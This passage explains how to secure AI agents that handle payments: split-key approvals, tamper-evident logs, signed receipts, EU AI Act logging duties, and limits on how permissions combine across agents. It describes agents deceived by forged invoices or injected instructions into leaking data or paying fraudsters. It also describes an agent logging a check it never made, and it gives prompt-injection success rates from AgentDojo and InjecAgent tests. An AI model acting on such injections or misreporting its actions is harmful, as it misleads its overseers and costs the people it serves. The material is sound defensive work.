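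### Splitting a key among several approvers

Even with hardware protection, an attacker who controls the broker can still request signatures. It makes sense to require several approvals for a few resources, such as the firm's savings account or the payment company's signing key, so that no person or machine can act alone.

The mathematics goes back to 1979, when the cryptographer Adi Shamir showed how to split a secret into n shares so that any t of them can recover it. For t = 2, the method uses a straight line. Suppose the secret is 7. The owner picks a random slope, say 3, which gives the line f(x) = 7 + 3x. The owner, the bookkeeper and the firm's accountant receive one point each:

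f(1) = 10, f(2) = 13, f(3) = 16

Any two points determine the line, and the line gives the secret f(0). From the first two shares, the calculation is 2 × 10 − 13 = 7. One share alone is useless, because a line through it can cross x = 0 at any height. To require three shares, Shamir's method uses a curve with an x² term, and each additional required share adds the next power of x. Real systems calculate with remainders after division by a large prime number, so that a share doesn't hint at the size of the secret.

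To sign with a key split in this way, one computer would first have to reassemble it and would then hold the whole key. Threshold signatures avoid this by letting any t of the n holders sign together without rebuilding the key. Chelsea Komlo and Ian Goldberg introduced a widely used method, FROST, in 2020, and the Internet Research Task Force published a specification of it in 2024 as RFC 9591.

FROST produces Schnorr signatures, a type that suits splitting because its main formula only adds and multiplies. With private key s, a fresh secret number k and a number c computed by hashing the message together with public values, the signer calculates

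z = k + c × s

If the owner and the bookkeeper hold the shares s₁ and s₂, then s = 2s₁ − s₂, as in the example. They can therefore calculate z in two parts:

z₁ = k₁ + c × 2s₁

z₂ = k₂ − c × s₂

The sum z₁ + z₂ equals k + c × s, where k = k₁ + k₂. In the first round of FROST, each signer picks fresh random numbers and publishes commitments that don't reveal them. In the second round, each signer sees the message, computes one part and sends it to a coordinator, which adds the parts. FROST also makes each signer's k depend on the message and everyone's commitments, which stops an attacker from combining parts from different signing sessions.

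The payment company checks an ordinary signature with one public key. It doesn't need to know that the firm split the key, but it also can't tell which two people signed, so an investigator would need the signers' own records to find out. If one computer generates the key and hands out the shares, that computer briefly holds the whole key. Other protocols avoid this by letting the holders create their shares jointly.

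### Approvers that make the same mistake

A thief who steals one share of a two-of-three key can't sign anything. But if a forged invoice deceives two of the holders, they will sign the payment themselves. The protection from extra approvals therefore depends on whether the approvers make mistakes independently.

Suppose a firm has AI agents review large payments, and a convincing forgery fools each of them one time in ten. If three agents must all approve and their errors are independent, the forgery gets through with a probability of 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one time in a thousand. If the three agents are copies of one model that always err together, it gets through one time in ten, the same as with a single agent. The table also shows how many genuine payments the firm would block if each agent wrongly refused one in ten, independently of the others:

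| Approvals needed | Forgeries accepted, independent errors | Forgeries accepted, identical errors | Genuine payments blocked, independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| The only approver | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Any two of three | 2.8% | 10% | 2.8% |
| All three | 0.1% | 10% | 27.1% |

A little correlation removes most of the benefit. If the three agents make the same judgment in a tenth of cases and judge independently in the rest, the forgery gets past all three with probability 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.001 = 0.0109, or about one time in 92. That is nearly eleven times as often as with full independence.

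Copies of one model are likely to err together, because they read the same invoice and respond to it in similar ways. Chinaei similarly argues that a security check that relies on the model under attack shares that model's weaknesses. Models from different companies may be fooled by different forgeries, but the firm would have to measure how often the same forgery fools both. Human approvers can also fail together, for example if each assumes that the others have read the invoice.

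Ganesan's design sends risky actions to a person's phone for approval. The phone shows a summary of the exact action, and the approval is a signature that covers only that action, so a deceived agent can't change the payee afterward or use the approval twice. But a person who sees "320 euros to Northside Paper" can't tell from the screen whether the paper arrived.

The firm gains more from approvers that check different evidence. One could be a fixed rule that compares the supplier's bank account with the one used for earlier payments. Another could be the bookkeeper, who calls the supplier before signing, using a phone number that isn't from the invoice.

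## How tamper-evident logs work and what they leave out

When two holders of a split key approve a payment, only their own records show who signed, and anyone who can edit those records can hide a signer. People can still edit a tamper-evident log, but someone who kept an earlier fingerprint of the log can detect the edit.

### Hash chains

The simplest tamper-evident log is a hash chain. The program that writes the log hashes each entry xᵢ together with the previous result:

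cᵢ = H(cᵢ₋₁ ‖ xᵢ)

The log of the firm's assistant might begin like this:

- x₁: read invoice 17
- x₂: paid Northside Paper 320 euros
- x₃: filed invoice 17

If someone changes 320 to 3,200 in x₂, the stored c₂ no longer matches the entry. Correcting c₂ makes c₃ wrong, and so on to the end of the log.

An intruder who controls the whole log can change an entry and recompute every hash that depends on it. Computing a hash requires no secret, and recomputing a million takes a few seconds. The new chain then passes every check that anyone can make on the log alone. The change can be detected only if someone else has an old hash. If the firm's accountant noted c₃ on Friday, the recomputed c₃ won't match it on Monday. The protection therefore comes from the accountant's copy, and chaining the hashes keeps that copy to 32 bytes however long the log is.

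### Keys that change after every entry

Some machines can't hand out a fingerprint after every entry because they are out of contact for long periods. Schneier and Kelsey (1998), in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, give the example of an electronic wallet that only occasionally connects to a bank. Their method protects the wallet's old entries even if a thief later takes full control of it:

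1. The wallet and the bank's computer agree on a secret key A₀.
2. For entry j, the wallet encrypts the entry, adds the result to a hash chain, and uses the key Aⱼ to compute an authentication tag for the chain's latest value.
3. It computes the next key, Aⱼ₊₁ = H(Aⱼ), and erases Aⱼ.

A thief who takes over after entry 500 finds only A₅₀₁. Nobody can run a hash function backward, so the thief can't recover the earlier keys needed to read or replace the first 500 entries. The thief can delete some of them, but the bank will find the gap because it knows A₀ and can compute every later key. Cutting off the end of the log also fails, because each log has to finish with a closing record and the thief lacks the key to forge one at an earlier position.

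Each entry also has its own encryption key, which depends on the type of entry. The bank can therefore give an auditor the keys to read only some types, and none of those keys lets the auditor change anything. The small firm could let an accountant read the assistant's payment entries but not its mail entries.

The method can't protect entries written after the takeover, because from then on the thief decides what the wallet writes. Kelsey repeated this caveat in an email quoted in *Interesting bit of a quote* (Travis H., 2006), saying that such logs "only work if the logging machine is honest when the logs are written." The method also can't prevent deletion, and can reveal it only after the wallet contacts the bank again.

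Most AI agents run on servers with a constant internet connection. For such machines, Schneier and Kelsey advise sending each log entry to a trusted computer immediately. The changing keys are then useful mainly during an outage. The trusted computer must be completely trustworthy, since anyone with A₀ can write a whole false log. If the firm owns both machines, its log won't convince an outsider.

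### Merkle trees

Checking one entry in a hash chain can take a lot of data. To prove to the accountant that a payment is in the log, the operator has to supply everything recorded after it. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, calculated that in a chain of 80 million events, the proof for a randomly chosen event would contain 40 million hashes on average, or about 800 megabytes.

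They replaced the chain with a Merkle tree, in which the program hashes entries in pairs, then pairs of pairs, until one hash remains. For a log with eight entries, it first hashes each entry to get h₁ to h₈. It then computes:

- four hashes of pairs: h₁₂ = H(h₁ ‖ h₂), and likewise h₃₄, h₅₆ and h₇₈
- two hashes of four entries each: h₁₂₃₄ = H(h₁₂ ‖ h₃₄) and h₅₆₇₈ = H(h₅₆ ‖ h₇₈)
- the root: R₈ = H(h₁₂₃₄ ‖ h₅₆₇₈)

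The root is the log's fingerprint. Suppose the accountant has R₈ and wants to know whether entry 3, a payment, is in the log. The operator sends the entry and three hashes: h₄, h₁₂ and h₅₆₇₈. The accountant then calculates:

1. h₃, by hashing the entry
2. h₃₄ = H(h₃ ‖ h₄)
3. h₁₂₃₄ = H(h₁₂ ‖ h₃₄)
4. H(h₁₂₃₄ ‖ h₅₆₇₈), which should equal R₈

This is an inclusion proof. To pass off a different payment as entry 3, the operator would have to find two inputs with the same hash, which is infeasible. Before hashing, real logs also put one marker byte in front of each entry and a different one in front of each pair of hashes, so that nobody can present a pair as an entry.

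A consistency proof shows that a longer log extends a shorter one. If the accountant noted the root R₄ = h₁₂₃₄ when the log had four entries, the operator needs to send only one hash, h₅₆₇₈, when the log has eight. The accountant computes H(R₄ ‖ h₅₆₇₈) and compares it with R₈. If they match, the first four entries are the same in both logs.

Most consistency proofs need more than one hash because the old log rarely fills exactly the left branch of the new tree. To show that the eight-entry log extends a six-entry one, the operator sends h₁₂₃₄, h₅₆ and h₇₈. The first two give the old root, H(h₁₂₃₄ ‖ h₅₆), and all three give the new one.

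Doubling the size of a log adds one hash to an inclusion proof. An inclusion proof for a log with 2²⁰ entries, a little over a million, contains 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes. A consistency proof for that log contains at most 21 hashes.

Crosby and Wallach tested their design on four million events from 13 servers in their department, which they replayed 20 times to get 80 million. Proofs for random entries averaged 3,100 bytes, more than the bare hashes would take, partly because this tree also stored details for searching. On one processor core, the program added 1,750 events per second, and signing the new root each time took 83% of the work. They estimated that it could add 10,500 events per second if other hardware did the signing. Their 13 servers had produced about ten per second, so even in 2009 speed was no reason to do without such a log. The program could produce 8,600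 proofs per second for recent entries but only 32 for old entries scattered across the disk.

The operator can store the largest payment in each branch of the tree and include that figure in the branch's hash. If an auditor asks for all payments above 500 euros, the operator can then prove that the branches left out of the answer contain none. The same technique lets an operator delete old entries and prove that they were all of a kind the rules allow it to delete. In one test, Crosby and Wallach deleted everything except one server's events, which removed 98% of the events and 95% of the tree.

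These proofs help only if someone asks for them. An operator who knows that no one will check a certain root can change the entries beneath it. Auditors don't have to check every root, though. If they check a random 1% and the operator changes entries under 500 roots, the operator has a 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%, chance of escaping every check.

### Different versions for different readers

A dishonest operator can also keep two logs, showing the accountant one that contains a false payment and the firm's owner one without it. This is called a split view. Every proof succeeds because both logs are append-only and each reader compares new roots only with earlier roots from the same log. The readers can expose the split view by comparing the roots they received. If the operator signed two different roots for the same log length, the signatures prove the deception.

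The best-known system with this problem is Certificate Transparency, which protects websites. If a certificate authority mistakenly certifies an impostor's key for a bank's website, the impostor can pose as the bank. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (RFC 9162), describe how public logs make such mistakes visible:

1. The authority submits the certificate to a log.
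2. The log's operator returns a signed timestamp, which is a promise to add the certificate within a fixed time.
3. The browser can refuse any certificate that comes without such timestamps.
4. The bank, or a monitoring service, reads every new entry and looks for certificates that the bank didn't request.

If the certificate never appears in the log, anyone with the signed timestamp can prove that the operator broke its promise to add it. Browsers can also require timestamps from several logs, so a dishonest authority would need help from more than one operator.

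But Laurie and colleagues concede in RFC 9162 that an operator can defeat these audits with a split view, so users have to treat each log as a trusted third party. The RFC supplies proofs that would expose a split view if browsers and monitors compared the roots they receive, a practice known as gossip, but it doesn't define how they should do this.

Witnesses solve this by doing the comparison in advance. Valsorda's *Building a Transparent Keyserver* explains how they work using a small public directory of encryption keys. Whenever the directory's log grows, its operator sends each witness the new root and a consistency proof. The witness checks that the new version extends the last one it saw, then signs the root. Under the *tlog cosignature* specification, that signature means only that the witness verified consistency. A reader accepts a root only if enough witnesses have signed it.

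A witness needs to store only one root per log, so running one takes few resources, and volunteers offer the service for free. The witness never receives the entries, so the small firm could have its payment log witnessed without revealing any payees. Publishing each root in a newspaper or on a blockchain can serve the same purpose.

The number of signatures needed depends on how much the groups of signers overlap. Suppose there are n witnesses, the reader requires p signatures, and the monitor requires q. If the reader and monitor see different versions of the log, at least p + q − n witnesses must have signed both, which an honest witness never does. In Valsorda's example, there are ten witnesses and readers require three signatures, so monitors need eight to guarantee an overlap of at least one witness (3 + 8 − 10 = 1).

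Valsorda's directory uses three witnesses and requires two signatures. Any two pairs of witnesses overlap, so a split view needs one dishonest witness. But one of the three belongs to Geomys, Valsorda's organization, which also runs the directory. A dishonest Geomys could sign both versions, send one to each of the other two witnesses, and collect two signatures on each. A team at Google runs another of the three as a test witness and warns on transparency.dev that nobody should rely on its test witnesses for anything. These weaknesses matter little in a demonstration, but outsiders would still have to trust a firm that set up its log this way.

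An operator can also hide recent entries by giving monitors an old root with genuine signatures. Valsorda first overlooked this and later added a fix, which is to check the timestamp in each witness's signature.

### Unaltered, complete, true and read

Suppose the firm's payment log has a Merkle tree and independent witnesses. The owner might want to know four things about it:

- Unaltered: are the entries the same as when the program wrote them?
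- Complete: does the log contain everything the assistant did?
- True: did the events happen as the entries describe them?
- Read: has anyone looked at the entries?

Cryptography can establish only that log entries are unaltered, and only if the hash covers the whole entry. In Yakung's draft, the hash leaves out the agent's rights.

A log is complete only if all the assistant's requests go through the broker that writes it. If the assistant also has a copy of the payment key, it can pay suppliers directly, and the broker's log will pass every check even though those payments are missing. Numbering the entries makes it possible to detect that someone removed one, but not that an action bypassed the broker, because that action was never given a number.

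The owner can close this gap by making the log impossible to bypass, either by leaving the only copy of the key with the broker or by having the service reject anything that isn't in the log. Certificate Transparency takes the second approach, with browsers refusing certificates that the issuing authority hasn't logged. A macaroon that requires confirmation from a logging service does the same for a payment. Both depend on the browser or the payment company enforcing an access rule.

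A false entry can be hashed as easily as a true one. If the assistant writes "checked the supplier's bank details" without having checked them, the log will preserve the false statement. Crosby and Wallach accept that a malicious program could insert garbage, and promise only that nobody can change or hide the entry afterward. An entry can also be accurate but misleading, such as "Paid invoice 17" when invoice 17 was a forgery.

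Witnesses can confirm a log's roots without anyone reading its entries, so a record of false payments can go unnoticed. Valsorda compares a log without monitoring to a backup that no one can restore. Anthropic's first search, for example, missed the transcripts of its fourth security incident, even though they already existed. Someone who reads an alarming entry still has to act on it.

### Who writes the log

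The agent's own program, a gateway such as a broker, and the service that carries out the request can each keep a log. They see different parts of what happened:

| Log written by | What it can record | What it misses | Who could write false entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's program | instructions, text the agent read, steps it planned, every tool it called | anything the program leaves out, and reliable entries after a takeover | anyone who controls the agent's machine |
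| The gateway | requests through the gateway, the rule applied, refusals | requests by other routes, and the agent's reasons | whoever runs the gateway |
| The payment company | every payment from the account, by any route | requests that the gateway refused, the original instruction, and actions at other services | the payment company |

The agent's log is the most detailed and the least reliable. Only this log can show that a line in an invoice preceded a strange payment. But the program under investigation writes it, so Kelsey's caveat applies in full. If the model decides what to record, a deceived model can leave out the evidence even when no intruder is on the machine. It is safer to have the surrounding program record each tool call before the model sees the result.

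A gateway runs outside the agent's control, so a deceived agent can't edit the gateway's log. The gateway can also record the requests it refused, which never reach the payment company. But Jin and colleagues have to assume that their broker's log works correctly, so a firm that runs such a broker still needs outside witnesses to convince anyone else that its log can be trusted.

The payment company's log comes closest to what the owner cares about, because the company moves the money. But the company can't tell apart six agents that share a key, and it doesn't know what the owner originally asked for.

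An investigator learns the most by comparing the logs. A payment that appears in the company's record but not in the gateway's suggests that someone used the key by another route. If the gateway approved a payment that the company never made, the payment may have failed on the way, or the gateway's entry may be false. The logs need a shared reference for each action so that investigators can match the entries. They also need separate owners, since one person with access to both could change them to agree.

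### What a signed receipt proves

Logs at different organizations are hard to bring together, so some developers want each decision to produce a signed receipt that can travel by itself. Farley (2026), in *Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control*, proposes a format for agents' tool calls. A receipt for a payment might state:

- the tool: "pay"
- the decision: allow, deny or limit the rate
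- the time
- the issuer's name
- a hash of the policy in force

The gateway signs all of this with its private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the receipt years later without contacting the gateway.

A valid receipt proves that someone with the gateway's key signed that statement, but not that the payment took place, since the gateway may sign it before the payment company has received the request. The time on the receipt is whatever the gateway wrote. One optional field lets an agent label the round of work an action belongs to, and Farley points out that the signature protects the label from changes but doesn't show that the label is accurate.

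The receipt may not even show who received the money. To protect privacy, the draft forbids issuers to include prompts or the details of a tool call, such as a payment's payee and amount. A receipt can instead contain a hash of these details, so that someone with the original request can confirm that it matches. But the draft also allows a preview of the first 256 characters of the hashed data, which conflicts with the ban because it can expose a payee or a password.

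Anyone checking a receipt must get the issuer's public key from a source other than the receipt. If they rely on a key included in the receipt, a forger can write any statement, sign it with a new private key and include the matching public key. Farley calls a signature checked this way worse than none, because it gives false assurance. Farley added the rule after a public test of an earlier draft exposed the problem.

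Anyone who steals the gateway's private key can sign receipts with any date, including dates before the theft, so all the gateway's receipts become doubtful. A public log can show that some of them predate the theft. Farley describes sending receipts to Rekor, a public log run by the Sigstore project, whose inclusion proof shows that a receipt existed by a certain time. If the key was stolen in June, the thief can't have forged a receipt that entered the log in May.

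Receipts also can't show what is missing, because a gateway can withhold an embarrassing one. If each receipt includes the hash of the one before it, someone who has the later receipts can detect the gap. To compare records, Farley proposes a reference that two systems can each compute from the agent's name, the type of action, the rights it needs and the time. The references match only if both systems use exactly the same time, so one system has to send the time to the other.

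Farley's list of 11 implementations makes the format look more widely used than it is. Eight come from Farley's own projects. The other three are Microsoft software that reads receipts, an Amazon policy tool and Rekor itself, and none of them issues receipts. The draft was due to expire on October 27, 2026. Like other individual drafts, it isn't a standard.

### Record-keeping under the EU AI Act

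Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people identify risks and monitor how the system works. Articles 19 and 26 require the companies that provide these systems and the organizations that use them to keep any logs they control for at least six months, unless another law sets a different period.

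These duties were to apply from August 2, 2026. Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that an amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for standalone high-risk systems. For systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices, they apply from August 2028. The duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system wasn't postponed and has applied since August 2026. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the amendment mainly provided more time without fixing the Act's problems.

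Whether the Act's logging duties apply to an agent depends on the work it does. The Act doesn't define "agent". In *AI Agents Under EU Law*, Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) find that an agent that processes invoices isn't automatically high-risk, but one that assesses people's creditworthiness is. The duties probably wouldn't apply to the firm's assistant. If the owner also had it screen job applicants, it would be high-risk for that work.

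The logging articles don't require tamper-evidence, so a provider could meet the wording of Article 12 with an ordinary file that any administrator can edit. Two draft standards may set more exact requirements, one on logging, transparency and human oversight and the other on AI system logs. When Nannini and colleagues wrote in April, the first hadn't yet gone out for public comment, its text was confidential, and the European standards bodies hoped to finish by the end of 2026. The EU's AI Office had also published no guidance specifically on agents.

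Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent can't currently satisfy the Act if its behavior changes over time in ways that nobody can trace. A log of tool calls would help trace these changes only if it also recorded which model, instructions and tools the agent had at each moment.

Long retention also creates a privacy problem, because nobody can remove a person's data from a Merkle tree without detection. Valsorda's directory stores hashes in the log and keeps the data itself in an ordinary database. The operator computes the hash of each email address with a secret key, so outsiders can't discover addresses by guessing. If a user asks for deletion, the operator stops giving out the value that links the user to the entries. The tree stays intact, but new readers can't tell whose entries they are. The operator must safely store the original data before adding its hash to the log,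 because outsiders can't tell whether missing data was lost or is being hidden.

### Signatures that have to last

A signature on an access token has to resist forgery for only a few minutes, while one on a payment log may have to resist it for ten years. If someone learns in 2034 how to forge today's signatures, tokens from 2026 will have expired, but a forged receipt dated 2026 could still decide a lawsuit.

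Large quantum computers could break the signatures that most systems use today, including Ed25519, which Farley's draft requires every implementation to support. For new systems, Farley recommends ML-DSA-65, a version of a NIST signature standard that should resist quantum attacks. Hash functions are less vulnerable. Farley considers the draft's hash chains and Merkle trees safe against quantum computers and says only the signature on top needs to be replaced.

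In a 2024 draft, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards*, NIST proposed to stop allowing Ed25519 and similar signatures under its standards after 2035. A payment log signed in 2026 and kept for ten years would outlast that date.

Experts have had less time to look for flaws in the replacements. NIST chose them through a public competition whose finalists included a signature method called Rainbow. In *Breaking Rainbow Takes a Weekend on a Laptop* (2022), the cryptographer Ward Beullens showed how to recover the private key for one version of Rainbow in 53 hours on average. The attack doesn't work on ML-DSA, which uses different mathematics, but Rainbow had passed years of expert review before Beullens broke it.

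Token signers can switch to ML-DSA now and switch again if it fails. But records that must stay verifiable for ten years shouldn't rely on ML-DSA alone, because it could fail in that time. A log can carry two signatures from different algorithm families, so that a forger has to break both.

The operator can also protect old entries with a newer signature algorithm. A root covers every entry beneath it, so signing the root again can protect a million old entries at once. The operator has to do this before anyone can forge the old signatures, because afterward nobody could be sure that the root was genuine. Copies of the root that witnesses stored at the time would still help, because a forger can't change those.

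A Certificate Transparency log can't change its algorithms during its lifetime, so Laurie and colleagues have an operator who needs new ones freeze the log and start another. If the operator of an agent's log did the same and made the old log's final root the first entry in the new log, the new signatures would cover the old entries too. Farley's format, by contrast, allows receipts with different signature algorithms in one chain.

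The new signatures are much longer. An Ed25519 signature takes 64 bytes and an ML-DSA-65 signature 3,309, so a million separately signed receipts would need about 3.3 gigabytes for signatures instead of 64 megabytes. A Merkle tree avoids most of this extra storage because the operator signs only the root. Such a log could even use SLH-DSA, a NIST standard that relies only on hash functions, though its signatures take at least 7,856 bytes. Signing one root every minute would produce about 4 gigabytes of signatures a year, however many entries the agents produced.

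## Permissions that add up across many agents

Permitted actions can combine to produce a result nobody approved, even when the log of those actions is complete and unaltered. This combining is called composition. The firm's assistant poses the problem on its own, because it can both read a stranger's email and pay an invoice. The problem is harder to notice with many agents, because the permissions that combine belong to different programs.

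### Four tokens for 1,500 dollars

Suppose a coordinating agent has 5,000 dollars to spend and gives each of four helpers a token for 1,500 dollars. As in the travel example, every token passes the narrowing check, but together the helpers can spend 6,000 dollars.

A shared counter fixes this if every service can reach it and subtracts from it before accepting a payment. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* proves that no protocol can remove the need for that connection. Say 1,000 dollars remain when a network failure separates two helpers. Neither can tell whether the other has already spent the money, so if both may spend it while cut off, they can overspend. They can safely keep spending only if the money was divided beforehand, so that each dollar belongs to one helper. The coordinator could issue four tokens for 1,250 dollars each. A helper that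 finds a flight for 1,400 dollars then has to wait until another helper gives up part of its share, even if most of the 5,000 dollars is unspent.

Dividing the money also doesn't settle what to do when a payment goes missing. In an example from the same paper, a coordinator has permission for two paid actions and gives one each to helpers A and B:

1. B uses its permission.
2. A sends a payment request, but the reply gets lost.
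3. The software managing A assumes that A has failed and returns its permission to the coordinator.
4. B receives the returned permission and makes another payment.
5. A's payment, which was only slow, goes through.

The helpers have made three payments with permission for two. To prevent this, the system has to keep A's permission reserved until the payment service proves that it either made the payment or never will. No waiting period is long enough to replace that proof. At every moment, the accounts must satisfy

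issued = available + in transit + reserved + in doubt + spent + written off

If the proof never arrives, the system writes the money off, and nobody can spend it under that budget again. An agent that receives the same 1,000 dollars through two branches of a job must not count it as 2,000. The design stayed within its budget in tests with crashes, repeated messages and late payments, but the tests used only small models and two programs with a simple database. The design also requires every payment to pass through a gateway that enforces the rules.

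*Token Budgets* (2026) catalogs 63 incidents in which agents overran their budgets. It also describes a budget, written in the programming language Rust, that programs can move but not copy. The compiler rejects code that tries to spend the same budget twice or to keep a share it has handed to a helper. This prevents mistakes inside one program, but any code that is allowed to create budgets can still create another one.

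### A shared folder

The other case involves no money. The firm has a payroll agent, which prepares figures for the accountant, and a mail agent, which answers customers:

| Agent | Can read | Can write or send |
|---|---|---|
| Payroll agent | payroll folder, shared folder | shared folder |
| Mail agent | mailbox, shared folder | email to anyone |

The payroll agent can't send email, and the mail agent can't open the payroll folder. But if the payroll agent saves a salary list in the shared folder, the mail agent can attach it to a reply. This could happen by accident if the payroll agent saved the list there for the accountant and the mail agent chose the wrong attachment. An attacker could also cause the leak by deceiving either agent or both. An administrator who reviewed the two agents separately would probably have approved both.

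Security researchers studied a similar problem long before AI agents. *Detecting Cascade Vulnerability in Linear Time* (2000) deals with networks of computers that have each passed a security review. An attacker may be able to move secret data across such a network without defeating any computer rated high enough to be trusted with that transfer. The paper gives an algorithm that finds these routes in time proportional to the number of computers and links. The algorithm requires information on which data and users each computer handles, which is harder to establish for agents that choose their own steps.

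### Can a program prove that a right won't leak?

The access matrix shows who has which rights now. To find out who could obtain them later, a designer also needs the rules for changing the matrix. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, wrote such rules as short commands. Each command checks whether certain rights are present and then makes changes, which can add or delete a right, or create or destroy a subject or object. For example:

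if "own" ∈ M[owner, file], add "read" to M[friend, file]

A right leaks when a command puts it into a cell of the access matrix that didn't contain it before. Sharing a file is often legitimate, so the designer first removes trusted subjects from the matrix and then asks whether the others could spread the right. The starting matrix is safe for that right if no sequence of commands can leak it.

Harrison and colleagues proved that no procedure can answer this question for every set of commands and every starting matrix. They showed that a matrix can imitate a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape:

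1. Each cell of the tape becomes a subject, and each subject owns the next one, which keeps them in order.
2. A subject's rights over itself represent the symbol in its cell. The subject at the machine's current position also has a right that represents the machine's state.
3. Each move of the machine becomes a command that deletes the old symbol and state and adds the new ones. If the machine needs more tape, the command creates another subject.

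The right that represents the machine's final state appears in the matrix exactly when the machine reaches that state. Mathematicians already knew that no procedure can decide for every machine whether this will happen. A procedure that could answer every question about leaks would also decide this, so it can't exist.

This means that no tool can check the safety of every possible permission system, though it may still be possible to prove that a particular system is safe. But Harrison and colleagues also showed that, for some fixed sets of commands, no procedure can determine safety for every starting matrix. A company that lets agents create other agents and pass on rights under conditions they choose could end up with such a system.

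Limiting the number of agents helps only in theory. If no command can create anything, a program can in principle try every possibility, but Harrison and colleagues showed that the problem then belongs to a class that probably requires exponential time. They also found a procedure for systems in which each command makes only one change, but such systems can't create a file and record its owner in one step. Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, later corrected an error in the proof of how hard this restricted case is. The proof that the general question is undecidable doesn't depend on that case.

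### Take-grant: fixed rules and a fast test

A designer can get an answer by accepting simpler rules. The take-grant model represents subjects and objects as points and rights as labeled arrows between them. It has only four rules:

- Take: a subject with the "take" right over y can copy any right that y has.
- Grant: a subject with the "grant" right over y can give y any right that it has itself.
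- Create: a subject can create a new subject or object and have any rights over it.
- Remove: a subject can give up its rights.

*A linear time algorithm for deciding subject security* (Lipton and Snyder, 1977) gives a test whose running time grows only in proportion to the size of the graph. If every point is a subject, an agent can obtain a right exactly when a chain of take and grant arrows, each pointing either way, connects it to a subject that already has that right.

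It may seem odd that the direction doesn't matter. Suppose the assistant can grant rights to the payroll agent but can't take any from it. The two can still get the payroll agent's read access to the assistant:

1. The assistant creates a drop box and has take and grant rights over it.
2. It gives the payroll agent the grant right over the drop box.
3. The payroll agent grants the drop box the right to read the payroll folder.
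4. The assistant takes that right from the drop box.

A designer can use a computer to check thousands of agents quickly if they pass on rights only in these four ways. If 40 agents can all delegate to each other, for example, any of them can obtain any right that one of them has, as long as they cooperate. To prevent this, the designer has to remove enough delegation links to split the agents into separate groups.

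The test assumes that every agent will cooperate. In *Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, Snyder (1980) calculated the smallest number of subjects that must act for a right to reach a given recipient. That number is two in the drop box example. A designer can read it as the number of agents an attacker has to control or deceive. As with the approvers of a payment, a high number gives less protection if the agents are copies of one model.

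Snyder also examined theft, in which an agent obtains a right that none of its original holders gives away. An agent can do this if it can obtain the take right over one of the holders. A coordinator that can read its helpers' credentials has something close to a take right over all of them, so its access to those credentials deserves particular attention. Finding out afterward who took part in a theft is harder, because the conspirators can delete the rights they used. A tamper-evident log of delegations would preserve that evidence.

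In the shared folder case, the take-grant test would find no leak. Reading and writing ordinary text doesn't transfer rights, so the mail agent never gains the right to read the payroll folder, even while it sends out the salary list. Harrison and colleagues' model can represent this kind of access, for example by giving one subject the right to read a file through another. Their "indirect read" command adds the read right and immediately deletes it, so the leak test detects the transfer. But somebody has to anticipate the indirect route and write a command for it.

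### Limits for a whole session

Another approach is to restrict which actions can follow each other. Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, does this with a gateway that checks every action against what the agents have already done in the same session. Each agent has a scope with four parts:

S = (R, A, D, X)

R is the set of resources the agent may use, A is the set of action types it may take, and D is the set of data classes it may handle. X is a set of pairs of action types that may not both occur in the same session. Once one has occurred, the gateway refuses the other.

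When an agent delegates, the gateway combines its scope S₁ with the scope S₂ for the recipient's role:

S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)

The recipient can use only the resources, actions and data that both scopes allow, and it must obey every forbidden pair from either scope. Suppose the coordinator's scope forbids combining "read payroll" with "send outside", and the mail agent's role forbids combining "open web link" with "send outside". The mail agent then has both restrictions, and so does any helper it starts. Because the forbidden pairs from both scopes are merged, delegation can add forbidden pairs but can't remove any.

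The gateway keeps one history for the whole session. When the payroll agent reads the payroll folder, the gateway adds "read payroll" to that history and then stops the mail agent from sending anything outside. This prevents the leak through the shared folder, but it also blocks harmless replies to customers for the rest of the session.

Forbidding pairs of actions isn't always enough. An agent could read a confidential document, copy its contents elsewhere, and send the copy to a colleague, although each pair of these steps is common in ordinary work. The gateway can therefore also forbid longer sequences, even if other actions come between the steps.

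Muruaga proves that no sequence of permitted actions can cause a forbidden outcome if, for each such outcome, X contains at least one pair of actions needed to cause it. The outcome would require both actions, and when an agent attempted the second, the gateway would find the first in the history and refuse. The person who starts a session can make exceptions by declaring a task that needs both actions, such as emailing payroll figures to the accountant. The proof then covers only the remaining pairs. The agents can't add exceptions.

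The gateway also tracks budgets, including one for how much damage the agents could do. Muruaga proves that this potential damage never increases from one agent to the next in a delegation chain. But the theorem only limits each agent relative to its parent, so four helpers could each stay within their parent's limit and still exceed it together. Preventing this requires counting all four against a shared total.

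### Results for data theft, destruction and manipulation

Muruaga reports 3,154 test instances. They include 949 AgentDojo task-attack pairs that measure how much useful work agents still complete, and 609 that measure security. The two groups overlap, so the total overstates the number of separate cases.

For the AgentDojo security tests, Muruaga inserted the attacker's action after the agent's first legitimate step. This shows what the gateway does when the model fails to resist. These are the shares of attacks that succeeded in the main tests:

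| Test | Type of attack | Without the gateway | With the gateway |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | data theft (exfiltration) | 75–100% | 0% |
| AgentDojo | destruction | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| AgentDojo | manipulation | 90.5% | 12.1% |
| InjecAgent | data theft | 100% | 0% |
| InjecAgent | direct harm | 100% | 60.4% |

The gateway does best against data theft because stealing data usually takes two steps, reading and sending, while destruction and manipulation can take just one step. To stop one-step attacks, the gateway compares the action with the task the user declared at the start. If the task includes writing to a calendar, the gateway can't distinguish a wanted entry from an attacker's, because both are "write" actions. Of the 18 AgentDojo attacks that succeeded, 14 did so because of this kind of overlap. The other four succeeded because the list didn't include the pair of reading and deleting.

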